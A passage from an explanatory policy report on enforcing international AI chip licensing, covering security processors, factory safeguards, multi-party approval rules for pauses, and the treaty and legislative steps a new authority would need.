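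Rivals could make the protective enclosures for each other's chips, since each side would want the other's chips to be secure. They could not make each other's licence-checking processors, because one side might hide a flaw that let it restrict the other side's chips. Duplicating the processor would avoid this problem, but in Aarne and Petrie's example it would raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, adding about $1,550 to a $31,000 accelerator.

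The factories would then have to be trusted too, and Aarne and Petrie would add technical safeguards to the inspections there. Some manufacturing machines might block production of a different security processor unless the international body approved it, and the factory could not choose which laboratory tested which processors.

The new authority would need rules for when a member fails to respond. If every member had to sign each licence, silence would have the same effect as a refusal, and a cyberattack on one office could start a pause that nobody had chosen. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. Here, that would mean letting chips keep running after one or two refusals. The authority could also store some signed licences for emergencies, but whoever controlled them could use them to delay a deliberate pause.

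No existing international body has this kind of power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot switch off a reactor. In the United States, a treaty creating such a body would need the support of two-thirds of the senators present. Congress would still have to pass the domestic licensing law, and that law would also need to stop federal agencies from issuing their own licences.
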